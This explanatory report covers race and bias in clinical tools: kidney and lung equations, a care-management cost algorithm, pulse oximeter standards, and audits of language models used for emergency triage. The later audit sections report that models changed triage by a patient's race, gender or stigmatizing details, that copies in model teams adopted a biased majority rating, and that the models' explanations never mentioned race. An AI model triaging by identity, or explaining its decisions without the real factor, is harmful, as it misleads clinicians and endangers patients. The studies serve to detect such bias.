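The Kidney Failure Risk Equation is a downstream model that predicts the risk of kidney failure within two or five years from estimated GFR, age, sex and the amount of protein in the urine. Its developers fitted it to GFR estimates from the 2009 equation, so a laboratory that replaces that equation gives the model different estimates from those it was fitted to.

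Suppose both women have a creatinine of 2.0 and a urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio of 300 mg/g. With the 2009 estimates, the North American version of the formula gives the Black woman a five-year risk of 18% and the White woman a risk of 28%. With the 2021 estimate, it gives both women a risk of 24%.

*The Kidney Failure Risk Equation* (2023) tested the switch in 59 cohorts with 312,424 patients and found that the model remained accurate and well calibrated overall. It underpredicted risk in patients with estimates of 45 to 59 and overpredicted five-year risk in older adults. Good overall calibration is reassuring for a hospital that doesn't want to refit the model, but it is weak evidence of good calibration within either racial group, because opposite shifts like those in the two women's risks can cancel out when the groups are pooled.

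Kidney function matters much less in models of heart disease. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The 2021 equation lowered estimates of kidney function in the African Surinamese and Ghanaian participants, and slightly more of them met the definition of kidney disease, but predicted cardiovascular risks were virtually identical with either equation. As in the oxygen experiment, changing one input had little effect on a model with several stronger inputs.

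### Transplant waiting time

In the United States, a patient can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant before dialysis once their estimated GFR falls to 20. At the creatinine level where the new equation gives the Black woman a GFR of 20, the old one gives about 21.8. If she were losing 2 points a year, the old equation would have delayed the start of her waiting time by nearly a year.

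Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. The median time to reach the threshold was 13.9 years with the race term and 12.0 years without it. The researchers removed the term from the old equation, and this lowers estimates by 14%. The 2021 equation should have a smaller effect because it lowers them less.

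The national transplant network banned race-based estimates for new listings in 2022. In January 2023 it ordered hospitals to search old records for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier and to credit them with the lost time. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives figures from Khazanchi and colleagues' study of 181,314 candidates. Hospitals credited 21,119 people with a median of 1.7 years, and one person received 21.2 years. By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited candidates had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

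The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, but it fell equally fast among other candidates, so the decline doesn't indicate that the policy's effect wore off. The "before" period was only a year long, and the ban for new listings took effect midway through.

Kidneys from deceased donors are scarce, so moving one candidate up the list moves others down. The transplant rate among non-Black candidates changed by −0.6 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant (−1.8 to 0.7). (HCPLive prints the 0.6 without its minus sign, but the interval implies that it is negative.) If every extra transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for a non-Black candidate, the rate among non-Black candidates would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000, given the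 sizes of the two groups. The interval makes a fall that large unlikely but is compatible with one up to three-quarters of that size. The total number of transplants was also growing, which could hide such a loss.

Some White patients also have to wait longer to qualify. A 58-year-old White woman with a creatinine of 2.6 had an estimate of 19.5 under the old equation and has 20.7 under the new one, so she no longer qualifies. The change also affects potential donors. AJMC's *Study Examines Clinical Implications of Removing Race From eGFR in CKD* reports an early estimate that removing the race term would raise the share of Black adults eligible for the waiting list from 0.66% to 0.71%, but would make another 2.1% ineligible to donate a kidney. Many living donors are relatives of the recipient, so some of those kidneys would have gone to Black patients.

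### The correction depended on old records

The Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time. Dividing the counts in HCPLive gives 37%, so the share depends on who is included. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes research by Jesse Schold that found extra time was given for 32% of Black candidates' listings, with wide variation between transplant centers.

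A candidate needed an old creatinine result to prove when they would have qualified, and people who had rarely seen a doctor often had none. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom 109 received credit and 104 lacked the required laboratory records. Most of the rest had already had a transplant or left the list, and nine had died.

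Schold points out that patients with better access to care probably had better access to old test results. The policy corrected an error in the equation, but who benefited depended on whose results were missing. Some people had no early results because they first learned of their kidney disease when their kidneys failed, and the equation may have contributed little to their delay.

### Lung function

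A spirometry test measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. The laboratory divides the result by the value predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older reference equations also used race and predicted lower values for Black patients. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient can each blow out 2.4 liters. If the equation predicts 3.0 liters for the Black patient and 3.5 for the White patient, their results are 80% and 69% of the predicted values. A race-neutral equation that predicts 3.3 liters for both gives each of them 73%.

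Global reference values for lung function that do not adjust for race became available in 2022, and the American Thoracic Society recommended them the following year. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Diao and colleagues projected the effects of the change by recalculating existing test results; they did not follow actual claims. Diagnoses of one broad type of lung impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

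The same lower number can count against a patient who needs surgery. In a 2023 experiment by Bonner and colleagues, surgeons read about a hypothetical Black patient with lung cancer. About four in five recommended removing a whole lobe of the lung, a standard operation for cure, when the breathing results were race-adjusted, compared with about half when the results were race-neutral. Surgeons worry that patients with weak lungs will not cope with losing a lobe. The new equation could therefore help a Black patient qualify for a disability payment but also make surgeons less likely to recommend an operation that might cure the cancer.

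A lower result helps a patient who needs a transplant. The Markup's *Is the Patient Black* (2025) reports that the race-adjusted test made it harder for Black people to get on the waiting list. Priority on the list also depends on other measurements, such as how much oxygen the patient needs, so the choice of equation should matter less there. Diao and colleagues found that the old and new equations ranked patients about equally well by their risk of death, including deaths on the transplant list. This supports using the simpler equation, but it does not show that a given percentage means the same degree of illness in each group.

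### How far hospitals have switched

The kidney equation spread quickly in the United States. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* notes that 30% of clinical laboratories reported using it by March 2022. Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, which accounted for over 40% of US test volume, had both switched by July. By late October, 70% of recent laboratory reports in a database covering 167 million patients used it.

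Four years later, the change is still incomplete, and *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes adoption across health systems as uneven. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients. Black patients in Europe therefore get the version that underestimated measured GFR by 7.1 points in the American tests.

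The pace of removing race from other tools has varied. WHYY reports that doctors are no longer supposed to use race to predict whether a vaginal birth will succeed after a cesarean, and that the American Heart Association has removed race from its calculator of heart disease risk. CERCA, a coalition of seven health systems in New York City, reports in its own evaluation that it had removed race from one of its three priority tools by 2023. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a review published in November by the health policy research organization KFF, finds that more and more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that use race.

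Training data that span several years at one of these hospitals will have both versions of the estimate in the same column. Recalculating every value from the raw creatinine measurements avoids this problem, if the hospital kept them.

### The case for removing race

Opponents of adjusting for race argue that it is the wrong kind of variable for these equations. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* notes that people often apply definitions of race inconsistently. An equation with a yes-or-no term for Black race has no correct setting for a patient with one Black parent. At a meeting of the National Academies, the kidney specialist Nwamaka Eneanya described a woman with one Black parent who identified as Black but asked her doctor to record her as White so that her estimate would qualify her for the transplant list.

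They also argue that the old equation, by raising Black patients' GFR estimates, could delay a referral, a place on the transplant waiting list, or the operation that prepares a blood vessel for dialysis. Eneanya also objected that clinicians often did not tell Black patients that the calculation used race. Two US kidney organizations set up a task force that spent ten months comparing 26 ways of estimating GFR. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the task force considered the consequences for care and patients' testimony as well as accuracy.

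### The case for keeping or adding race

Defenders of race adjustment first appeal to accuracy. *Retaining Race* argues that a given estimate should correspond to the same measured GFR for every patient, as it roughly did under the 2009 equation but does not under the 2021 one. It also objects that the push for immediate adoption left no room for debate.

In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues looked for a replacement for race in the creatinine equation. Even after they adjusted for many other factors that affect creatinine, leaving out race caused systematic misclassification. Estimates from cystatin C, a different substance in the blood, did not require adjusting for race. These results support the defenders' claim about creatinine, but they also offer a way to avoid the dispute by using cystatin C instead.

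Another argument for including race in a model is that it can compensate for racial differences in data quality, rather than represent biological differences. In the colorectal cancer study by Zink and colleagues, race terms improved calibration partly because the same recorded family history predicted risk differently in Black and White participants.

The two sides agree on much of the evidence about kidneys but disagree about which error is worse. If Black patients have usually reached specialists too late, an estimate that is somewhat too low may do less harm than one that is too high. But doctors also use the estimate to guide drug treatment and decide who may donate a kidney, and an estimate that is too low can cause harm there. They could instead keep the most accurate estimate and refer patients earlier, which would not affect drug decisions. This would not help the woman with one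 Black parent, because her estimate would still depend on which race someone recorded for her.

### When adding race lowers recall

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Zink and colleagues. They trained two small neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, to predict whether a patient would be admitted. Both used age, sex, time and mode of arrival, vital signs, triage level and the patient's main complaint, and one also used race. They repeated the training 50 times and averaged the predictions so that chance differences between runs would not look like an effect of race.

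AUROC hardly changed, at 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. But adding race lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. When the researchers shuffled the race labels, these differences almost disappeared. The last column of the table can be calculated from the published counts.

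| Group | Share admitted | Recall, without → with race | Share of flagged patients admitted, without → with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | 64.7% → 65.4% | 74.4% → 73.7% |
| Black | 28.4% | 53.5% → 43.2% | 64.9% → 70.6% |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | 48.9% → 38.9% | 61.7% → 69.4% |

Licoppe and colleagues warn that the lower recall could mean missed or delayed admissions. The lower recall does not by itself show this, because the label records whom the hospital admitted, not who needed a bed.

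The last column shows that adding race made the model better at predicting those decisions. Without race, flagged Black patients were much less likely to be admitted than flagged White patients, and adding race narrowed the difference. For Black patients, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions and raised about 774 fewer false alarms. About half of the patients who lost their flags had therefore been admitted, as expected if the model flags everyone with a predicted chance of admission above 50%.

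In both studies, including race moved each group's predictions toward the rate at which the label occurred in that group. Black participants in the cancer study developed cancer more often than predicted from the other inputs, so their predicted risk rose, but Black emergency patients were admitted less often than predicted, so theirs fell. Recall at a fixed threshold falls whenever a group's predictions fall, even if the label is perfect, so a biased label isn't needed to explain why the two studies had opposite results.

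Whether the fall is harmful depends on the label. Suppose that 35% of both Black and White patients with the same recorded symptoms need admission, but doctors admit 35% of the White patients and only 30% of the Black patients. A model with race predicts 30% for Black patients, which repeats the doctors' mistake. With this hospital's mix of Black and White patients, a model without race predicts about 33.6% for everyone, which is closer to the true figure for Black patients but still too low. If only 30% of the Black patients need admission, the model with race is right, and the model without race would lead doctors to admit too many of them.

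Evidence from the same city suggests that doctors treat similar patients slightly differently. In the matched Boston visits described earlier, the gap in admission rates between White and Black patients was 2.7 percentage points. The unmatched gap in MIMIC-IV is about 15 points, so most of it probably reflects differences in age and illness. Even the remainder may not reflect bias, because neither comparison accounts for chronic illness, and some patients refuse admission. Comparing deaths and return visits among patients sent home would help show whether it does. If Black patients fared worse than White patients with the same predicted chance of admission, that would suggest doctors had admitted too few of them.

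The cancer label is also imperfect because it counts only the tumors that are found. If doctors miss more tumors in Black patients, these patients' true risk is even higher than the model with race predicts, so correcting the label would strengthen the case for adjusting for race. Correcting the admission label, by contrast, could reverse the effect of race. Licoppe and colleagues recommend checking how race affects a model before including it, and suggest that race may be more suitable for audits than for prediction.

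### Judging a model by the decisions it leads to

Anderson and colleagues argue that comparing recall or calibration is not enough to judge fairness. A prediction helps or harms a patient only through what the clinician does next, so they would compare the expected value of the resulting decisions in each group. Their example is UTICalc, the calculator for urinary infections in young children, whose developers removed race from it in 2022.

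The change altered many recommendations. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Yet the average value of the decisions barely changed, because a wrong decision loses little value on average when a child's risk is near the threshold. UTICalc recommends a catheter at a risk of 2%, which implies that finding one infection is worth 49 unnecessary catheters. Suppose a model wrongly skips 1,000 children whose true risk is 2.5%. It misses 25 infections but spares 975 children an unnecessary catheter, which is worth as much as finding about 20 infections. The net loss is equivalent to missing about 5 infections. If the children's true risk were 10%, it would be equivalent to missing about 82.

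Removing race mostly changes decisions for patients near a threshold, where the two choices are almost equally good. Coots and colleagues compare models with and without race by *net benefit*, which credits each correctly flagged patient and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. Anderson and colleagues build on Coots and colleagues' earlier framework but use a full decision tree instead of net benefit, because the tree can include antibiotic resistance, untreated infections and risk aversion.

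Their evidence on fairness is less clear than their argument. The gap in expected utility between Black and other children shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068 after the developers removed race. The paper reports this change as not significant (P = 0.44), but it also gives the change as 0.0083 with a standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally be clearly significant. Removing race may therefore have made the outcomes slightly fairer.

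The argument also assumes that the threshold balances the harms to the patient, as a threshold for a catheter or an antibiotic should. The cut-off of 20 for transplant waiting time is instead meant to share out scarce kidneys. A patient at 21 may need a transplant almost as much as one at 19, but only the patient at 19 builds up waiting time. Disability ratings have similar cut-offs, and a veteran whose lung function is just on the wrong side of one loses the payment.

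## Audits of a care-management score and of language models

Companies that sell prediction models rarely let outsiders see the inputs, the label and the predictions together, so auditors often have to guess why a model treats two groups differently. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on all three to audit a commercial algorithm that US health systems were already using to choose patients for extra care.

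### A score that predicted cost

Care-management programs used the algorithm. These programs give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The care-management score's features came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrollment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the system sent their doctor information from the records and prompted the doctor to consider whether they would benefit from enrollment.

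Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at equal scores. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At a given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, kidney disease and anemia, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher.

The same scores were almost equally calibrated for Black and White patients when the outcome was cost, the label the algorithm was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked calibration only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

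The two results are consistent because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. But their average cost overall was higher because they were sicker. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All of these patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

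To estimate how many patients the bias affected, the researchers simulated swapping patients across the cut-off at the 97th percentile. Whenever a White patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, stopping when the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swaps raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better model would achieve less than the simulation, because the simulation uses the conditions that patients had in the year the score was meant to predict, and those data don't exist yet when a score is calculated. When the researchers trained a model to predict those conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-scoring group.

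### Why the label was the main problem

The researchers trained that model and two others on the same kind of inputs, again without race, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
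| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. But the group then accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which matters to a program that also aims to save money.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using the same predictors with a new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

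The original model's bias came mostly from its label, cost, though writers often cite the study as a case of biased input data. The inputs did contain some bias, since past costs make a Black patient look healthier than a White patient with the same illnesses. But changing only the label removed most of the gap, so the inputs must have held enough information to identify the sick Black patients. Better inputs would not have fixed the original model, because even with perfect data it would have correctly predicted that a Black patient with four chronic conditions would usually cost less than a White patient with four.

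Biased inputs and the cost component of the new label may still explain part of the remaining 16%. The count of chronic conditions also depends on diagnoses, so if doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true difference at equal scores would be larger than the measured 4.8 versus 3.8.

The 84% comes from a test on past data. The paper describes plans to build a better label into a later version, so it does not show how many more Black patients entered a program. Obermeyer and his colleagues hoped that other manufacturers would make similar changes, and he discussed how far the industry has come in KFF's June 2026 podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

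### The score as an input to doctors' decisions

For the doctors who decided on enrollment, the score was a measurement of need, and it had feature bias. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than other patients, as they are at the same oximeter reading. The doctors could have corrected for this because they also had information from each patient's records.

There is little sign that they did. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If it had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, which the paper reports is not significantly different (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. These simulations leave out some reasons for not enrolling, such as patients declining, so doctors may have had less choice in practice than in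 the simulations.

### Editing one detail of a record

Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer written questions, are harder to audit this way. They have no short list of weighted inputs, and they weren't trained on a single medical label that an auditor could examine. Auditors instead change one detail in a patient's record, such as "man" to "woman", and compare the model's answers to the two versions. Economists had used the same approach to test employers, with job applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

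Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* describes one of the largest audits of this kind. The audit tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient profiles, and collected 1.7 million recommendations. The models sometimes gave different recommendations about urgency, tests or treatment when only the profile had changed.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 descriptions of emergency visits and asked five models for a triage level on the usual five-level scale. The models changed their answers in 9.9% to 43.8% of the pairs.

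A language model can give different answers to the same question, so those rates alone do not measure bias. In a repeat test with nothing edited, Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer only 0.4% of the time, so the edit must have caused most of its 11.7% rate. The direction of the changes also matters. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but its changes favored women only slightly more often than men. When DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as it did the man. A calibration check would not have revealed this, because the model's triage levels matched hospital admissions about equally well for men and women.

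An average over all patients can hide an effect that appears in only some of them. Young and Matthews report that when Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) edited sex and race together in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, the models' preferences appeared in particular clinical situations.

Deleting the name, age and gender reduced Gemini-3-Flash's rate of changed answers to 0.5%. Deleting these details may not work when others hint at a patient's background. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such hints, each worded positively and negatively, and found that they could also bias triage.

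### Teams of language models

Some developers now combine several language models into a team, hoping the models will correct one another's mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether a team also corrects bias. The researchers made versions of 120 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital that differed only in the patient's race.

Each team consisted of five copies of the same model. Each copy first gave its own answer, a set of six numbers that included the triage level and whether to order tests or admit the patient. The copies then revised their answers twice after reading those of other copies. Finally, the model combined the five revised answers into one decision. The researchers compared four arrangements: every copy read all the others, each read its two neighbors in a ring, each read only the one before it in a chain, or one copy at a hub read the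 other four.

In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the model triaged the Black version of a case as more urgent than the White version, on average. The largest gap was 0.069 of a triage level, equivalent to moving about seven in every hundred cases up one level when the record listed the patient as Black. The table shows each model's lowest and highest gap across the four arrangements.

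| Model | Gap in the copies' first answers | Gap in the team's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.033 to 0.044 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| Mistral | 0.022 to 0.086 | 0.019 to 0.069 |
| MedGemma | 0.033 to 0.064 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 0.014 to 0.031 | 0.025 to 0.042 |
| Llama | 0.047 to 0.061 | 0.039 to 0.061 |

The data suggest that grouping copies of a model into a team did not remove the bias, but they are too noisy to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies the gap. The arrangement cannot affect the copies' first answers, because each copy gives its first answer before reading the others', yet Mistral's gap at this stage ranged from 0.022 to 0.086. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after the copies exchanged answers.

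In one case, the bias spread from copy to copy. Three of the five copies rated the Black version of the patient one level more urgent than the White version. After reading the others' answers, the remaining two switched to the majority's rating, and all five agreed from then on. A doctor who saw only this patient's record would find a reasonable rating with unanimous support.

The final step uses the copies' ratings as input, so it can inherit their bias without knowing the patient's race. When the researchers deleted every race word from that step's input, the gap changed by at most about 0.02 levels. Instructing the model to be fair at this step had just as little effect. Telling every copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. None of the models' 1,983 written explanations for decisions that differed between the two versions mentioned race.

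Tests on single models may not predict how a team of models will behave. Suppose five copies of a model vote independently on a borderline case, and each calls it urgent 60% of the time if the patient is Black and 40% of the time if the patient is White. The majority will call it urgent about 68% and 32% of the time, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to more than 36. If each copy's chances were 10% and 5%, the majority would call the case urgent less than 1% of the time for either patient, and the gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to less than 1.

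In this study, however, testing any of the five models alone with edited records would have revealed the racial gap, because the gap was already present in the first answers. The study's evidence for a bias that appears only in teams concerns sex. When a hub copy read the other four copies' answers, the gap in orders for medical imaging changed during the first exchange in ten cases, each time in favor of men. Ten cases are weak evidence, given how many models, arrangements and types of decision the researchers could have examined. The team's final decisions also showed no difference by sex, so this bias would not have changed the patients' care.

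Checking accuracy would not have revealed the racial gap, because each model's average error differed by at most 0.034 levels between the Black and White versions of the 60 cases with a recorded triage level.

More urgent triage may help the patients who get it, but it makes others wait longer. It could also offset some bias elsewhere if nurses underestimate how urgently Black patients need care. Wang and colleagues still consider it a harm because the rating depends on the patient's identity rather than their needs.

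Their proposed fix gives each of the five copies a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or no stated race. The team's decision is then the same whatever the patient's race, because the team always receives all five versions. The gap between the copies given the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94% when every copy received the output of all the others, but it grew in three of the five models when the copies worked in a chain. Giving every copy the version without race also removes the gap, with about the same accuracy, as long as nothing else in the record reveals the patient's race.

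### When a detail lowers the priority of a patient who gets worse

Most edited-record tests show that a model's answer changed, but not which answer was right. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas addressed this by using patients whose later condition they knew. They paired emergency patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source language models which patient should have priority. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), reports that the models did well above chance on the unedited records, which came from hospitals in California and Massachusetts.

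The researchers then added details to the records. Alexander (2026) reports the results of 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. When the patient who later got worse was described as a frequent visitor to the emergency department, the model switched its choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5% of comparisons. The frequent-visitor label did harm in every model and at both hospitals. Adding race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harm.

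Stigmatizing wording raised the rate of these errors by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points compared with neutral wording. But as in Huang and colleagues' experiment with invented patients, the two wordings did not always state the same facts. One comparison paired "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin that day faces different medical risks from one in stable treatment, so the difference in errors cannot be due to tone alone.

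The design also can't show whether a detail sometimes makes the model more accurate. Researchers add the detail only to the patient who later gets worse, so any drop in that patient's priority is an error. In real records, the same detail also appears for patients who stay well, and lowering their priority could make the choice between patients more accurate. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that lowers their priority would be right more often than wrong, though it would still wrongly lower the priority of frequent visitors who are getting worse.

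The absence of consistent harm from race is compatible with the small shift toward more urgent care for Black patients that Wang and colleagues found. Given such a shift, adding "Black" to the record of a patient who later deteriorates would tend to raise that patient's priority, and the UT Southwestern researchers would not have counted that as harmful.

### From an edited word to a real patient

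An edited-record test isolates the model's response to a word, because nothing else in the record changes. It does not measure how often the word appears in real records, though, and a word creates feature bias only if it appears more often in one group's records than in another's. In Liu and colleagues' data, stigmatizing words appeared in slightly more notes on Black patients than on White patients (24.2% versus 22.4%). If such words lowered a patient's priority 9% of the time, they would affect about 2.2% of Black patients and 2.0% of White patients. They would do considerable harm in both groups but widen the racial gap by fewer than two patients per thousand.

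The tests can also underestimate bias. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus warn that experiments can miss part of the effect of discrimination because few aspects of a person's situation are as easy to change as a name. Changing "White" to "Black" does not change the oxygen readings, missing tests or unrecorded diagnoses, which may differ between real Black and White patients.

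Edited-record tests also do not show whether patients are harmed, because that depends on what clinicians do with the model's answer. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital triage and described the findings on equity as projections that depend on assumptions rather than observed outcomes.

Of these audits, only the one by Obermeyer and colleagues examined a model already guiding patients' care, and they traced the bias mainly to the label. To look for feature bias in such a model, auditors could raise the SpO2 in each patient's record by a point or so, about the size of the oximeter's error in patients with darker skin, and count how many recommendations change. Young and Matthews cite a set of tests called DeVisE that already edits vital signs in intensive-care notes, but it is meant to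 check how language models respond, not to trace a known measurement error through a hospital's own system.

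## Correcting the measurement

A hospital whose oximeters read too high in some patients can buy better devices or correct the readings statistically. A better device also helps clinicians who act on the reading, whether or not a model uses it. But a hospital can only choose a better device if manufacturers' tests show which oximeters are accurate on dark skin.

### How manufacturers test an oximeter

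Manufacturers test an oximeter much as they calibrate it, by comparing its readings with arterial samples from healthy volunteers at SaO2 levels from 70% to 100%. Regulators summarize the errors with the root mean square described earlier, which they call Arms. If the average error is small, an Arms of 3 points means about two-thirds of readings fall within 3 points of the true value.

MedTech Dive notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 guidance requires a pulse oximeter study to include only 10 volunteers, two of whom must have dark skin. With so few dark-skinned volunteers, a device can pass on its pooled error even if it performs poorly for them. Suppose its root-mean-square error (Arms) is 2.5 points in eight lighter-skinned volunteers and 4.4 in two darker-skinned ones. The pooled Arms is √(0.8 × 2.5² + 0.2 × 4.4²), or 2.98, which is within a limit of 3. If a third of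 the volunteers had dark skin, the pooled Arms would be 3.26 and the device would fail.

The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, proposes a much larger study and a separate check for differences between skin tones. The table compares the two documents. Its 2013 figure for paired readings comes from Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*.

| | 2013 guidance | January 2025 draft |
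|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Paired readings | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Skin tone | At least two people with dark skin | At least a quarter of volunteers in each of three groups |
| Overall error (Arms) | No more than 3 points | Below 3 points, including the margin of error |
| Difference in average error between skin tones | No limit | Below 3.5 points at an SaO2 of 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points above 85% |

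Researchers would sort volunteers into the three groups by comparing their foreheads with the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin colors. They would also measure skin color with an instrument and calculate the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π.

Here L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is how yellow the skin is. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°, while skin with an L* of 30 and a b* of 10 has an angle of −63°. At least half of the darkest group should have an angle of −50° or lower.

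Skin color should be measured with an instrument because people judge it poorly by eye. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, a study of 34 volunteers, found that a common visual scale often classed people as dark when the instrument did not. A manufacturer could fill a quota for dark skin with these people and never test its oximeter on those most likely to get a wrong reading.

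Even the new draft limits would allow differences between skin tones that are large enough to matter to patients. Most of the differences that Martin and colleagues measured in five fingertip oximeters would fall within the draft limit for saturations above 85%. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91% and the oximeter's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance of a falsely reassuring reading above 92% is 31% if the device has no offset and 50% if it reads 1 point high on average.

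### Where the rules stand

The draft is not in force. In April 2026, the FDA's web page for it was still labeled "Not for implementation", and the 2013 guidance remains in place until the agency issues a final version. The final version would only be a recommendation.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has finished its own revision, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026). The new edition lowers the maximum Arms, calls for more volunteers with a more even spread of skin tones, and requires manufacturers to measure how average error varies with pigmentation. ISO published it on 10 April 2026 and withdrew the 2017 edition, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2026). The European version, CEN's *EN ISO 80601-2-61:2026* (2026), followed on 21 April. The FDA's draft still takes its laboratory procedure from the 2017 edition.

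Neither document replaces the oximeters that hospitals already own.

### When the choice of volunteers decides the result

Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (published in *Anesthesia and Analgesia*, April 2026), tested 34 oximeters against the old rules and the new ones they expected. In groups of 24 volunteers, 28 devices met the 2017 ISO standard, which allowed an Arms of up to 4 points, and 22 met the FDA's 2013 guidance. Under the expected new rules, 21 met ISO's criteria and one met the FDA's.

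The researchers then simulated drawing different groups of volunteers. Eighteen of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the group. A manufacturer whose device failed could therefore recruit new volunteers and might pass without any change to the device. The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to analyze everyone they enroll, which stops them from dropping volunteers with unfavorable results but not from repeating the study.

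The devices are better than their single pass under the FDA's draft criteria suggests. The draft requires the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit, and the interval is wider with the 24 volunteers tested than with the 150 the draft calls for. Suppose a device's true difference between dark and light skin is 0.5 points, and its average error varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5. With eight people in each group, the upper end of the interval would be about 2 points, above the limit of 1.5. With 50 in each group, it would be about 1.1. Hughes and colleagues found that more devices passed when the groups were larger.

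Only 11 of the 34 devices read higher in people with darker fingers than in people with lighter ones. The median difference among those 11 was 1.42 points, according to *We have been auditing the wrong layer*, an online essay about the study. If a hospital could see results like these before buying oximeters, it could avoid much of the average bias by choosing carefully.

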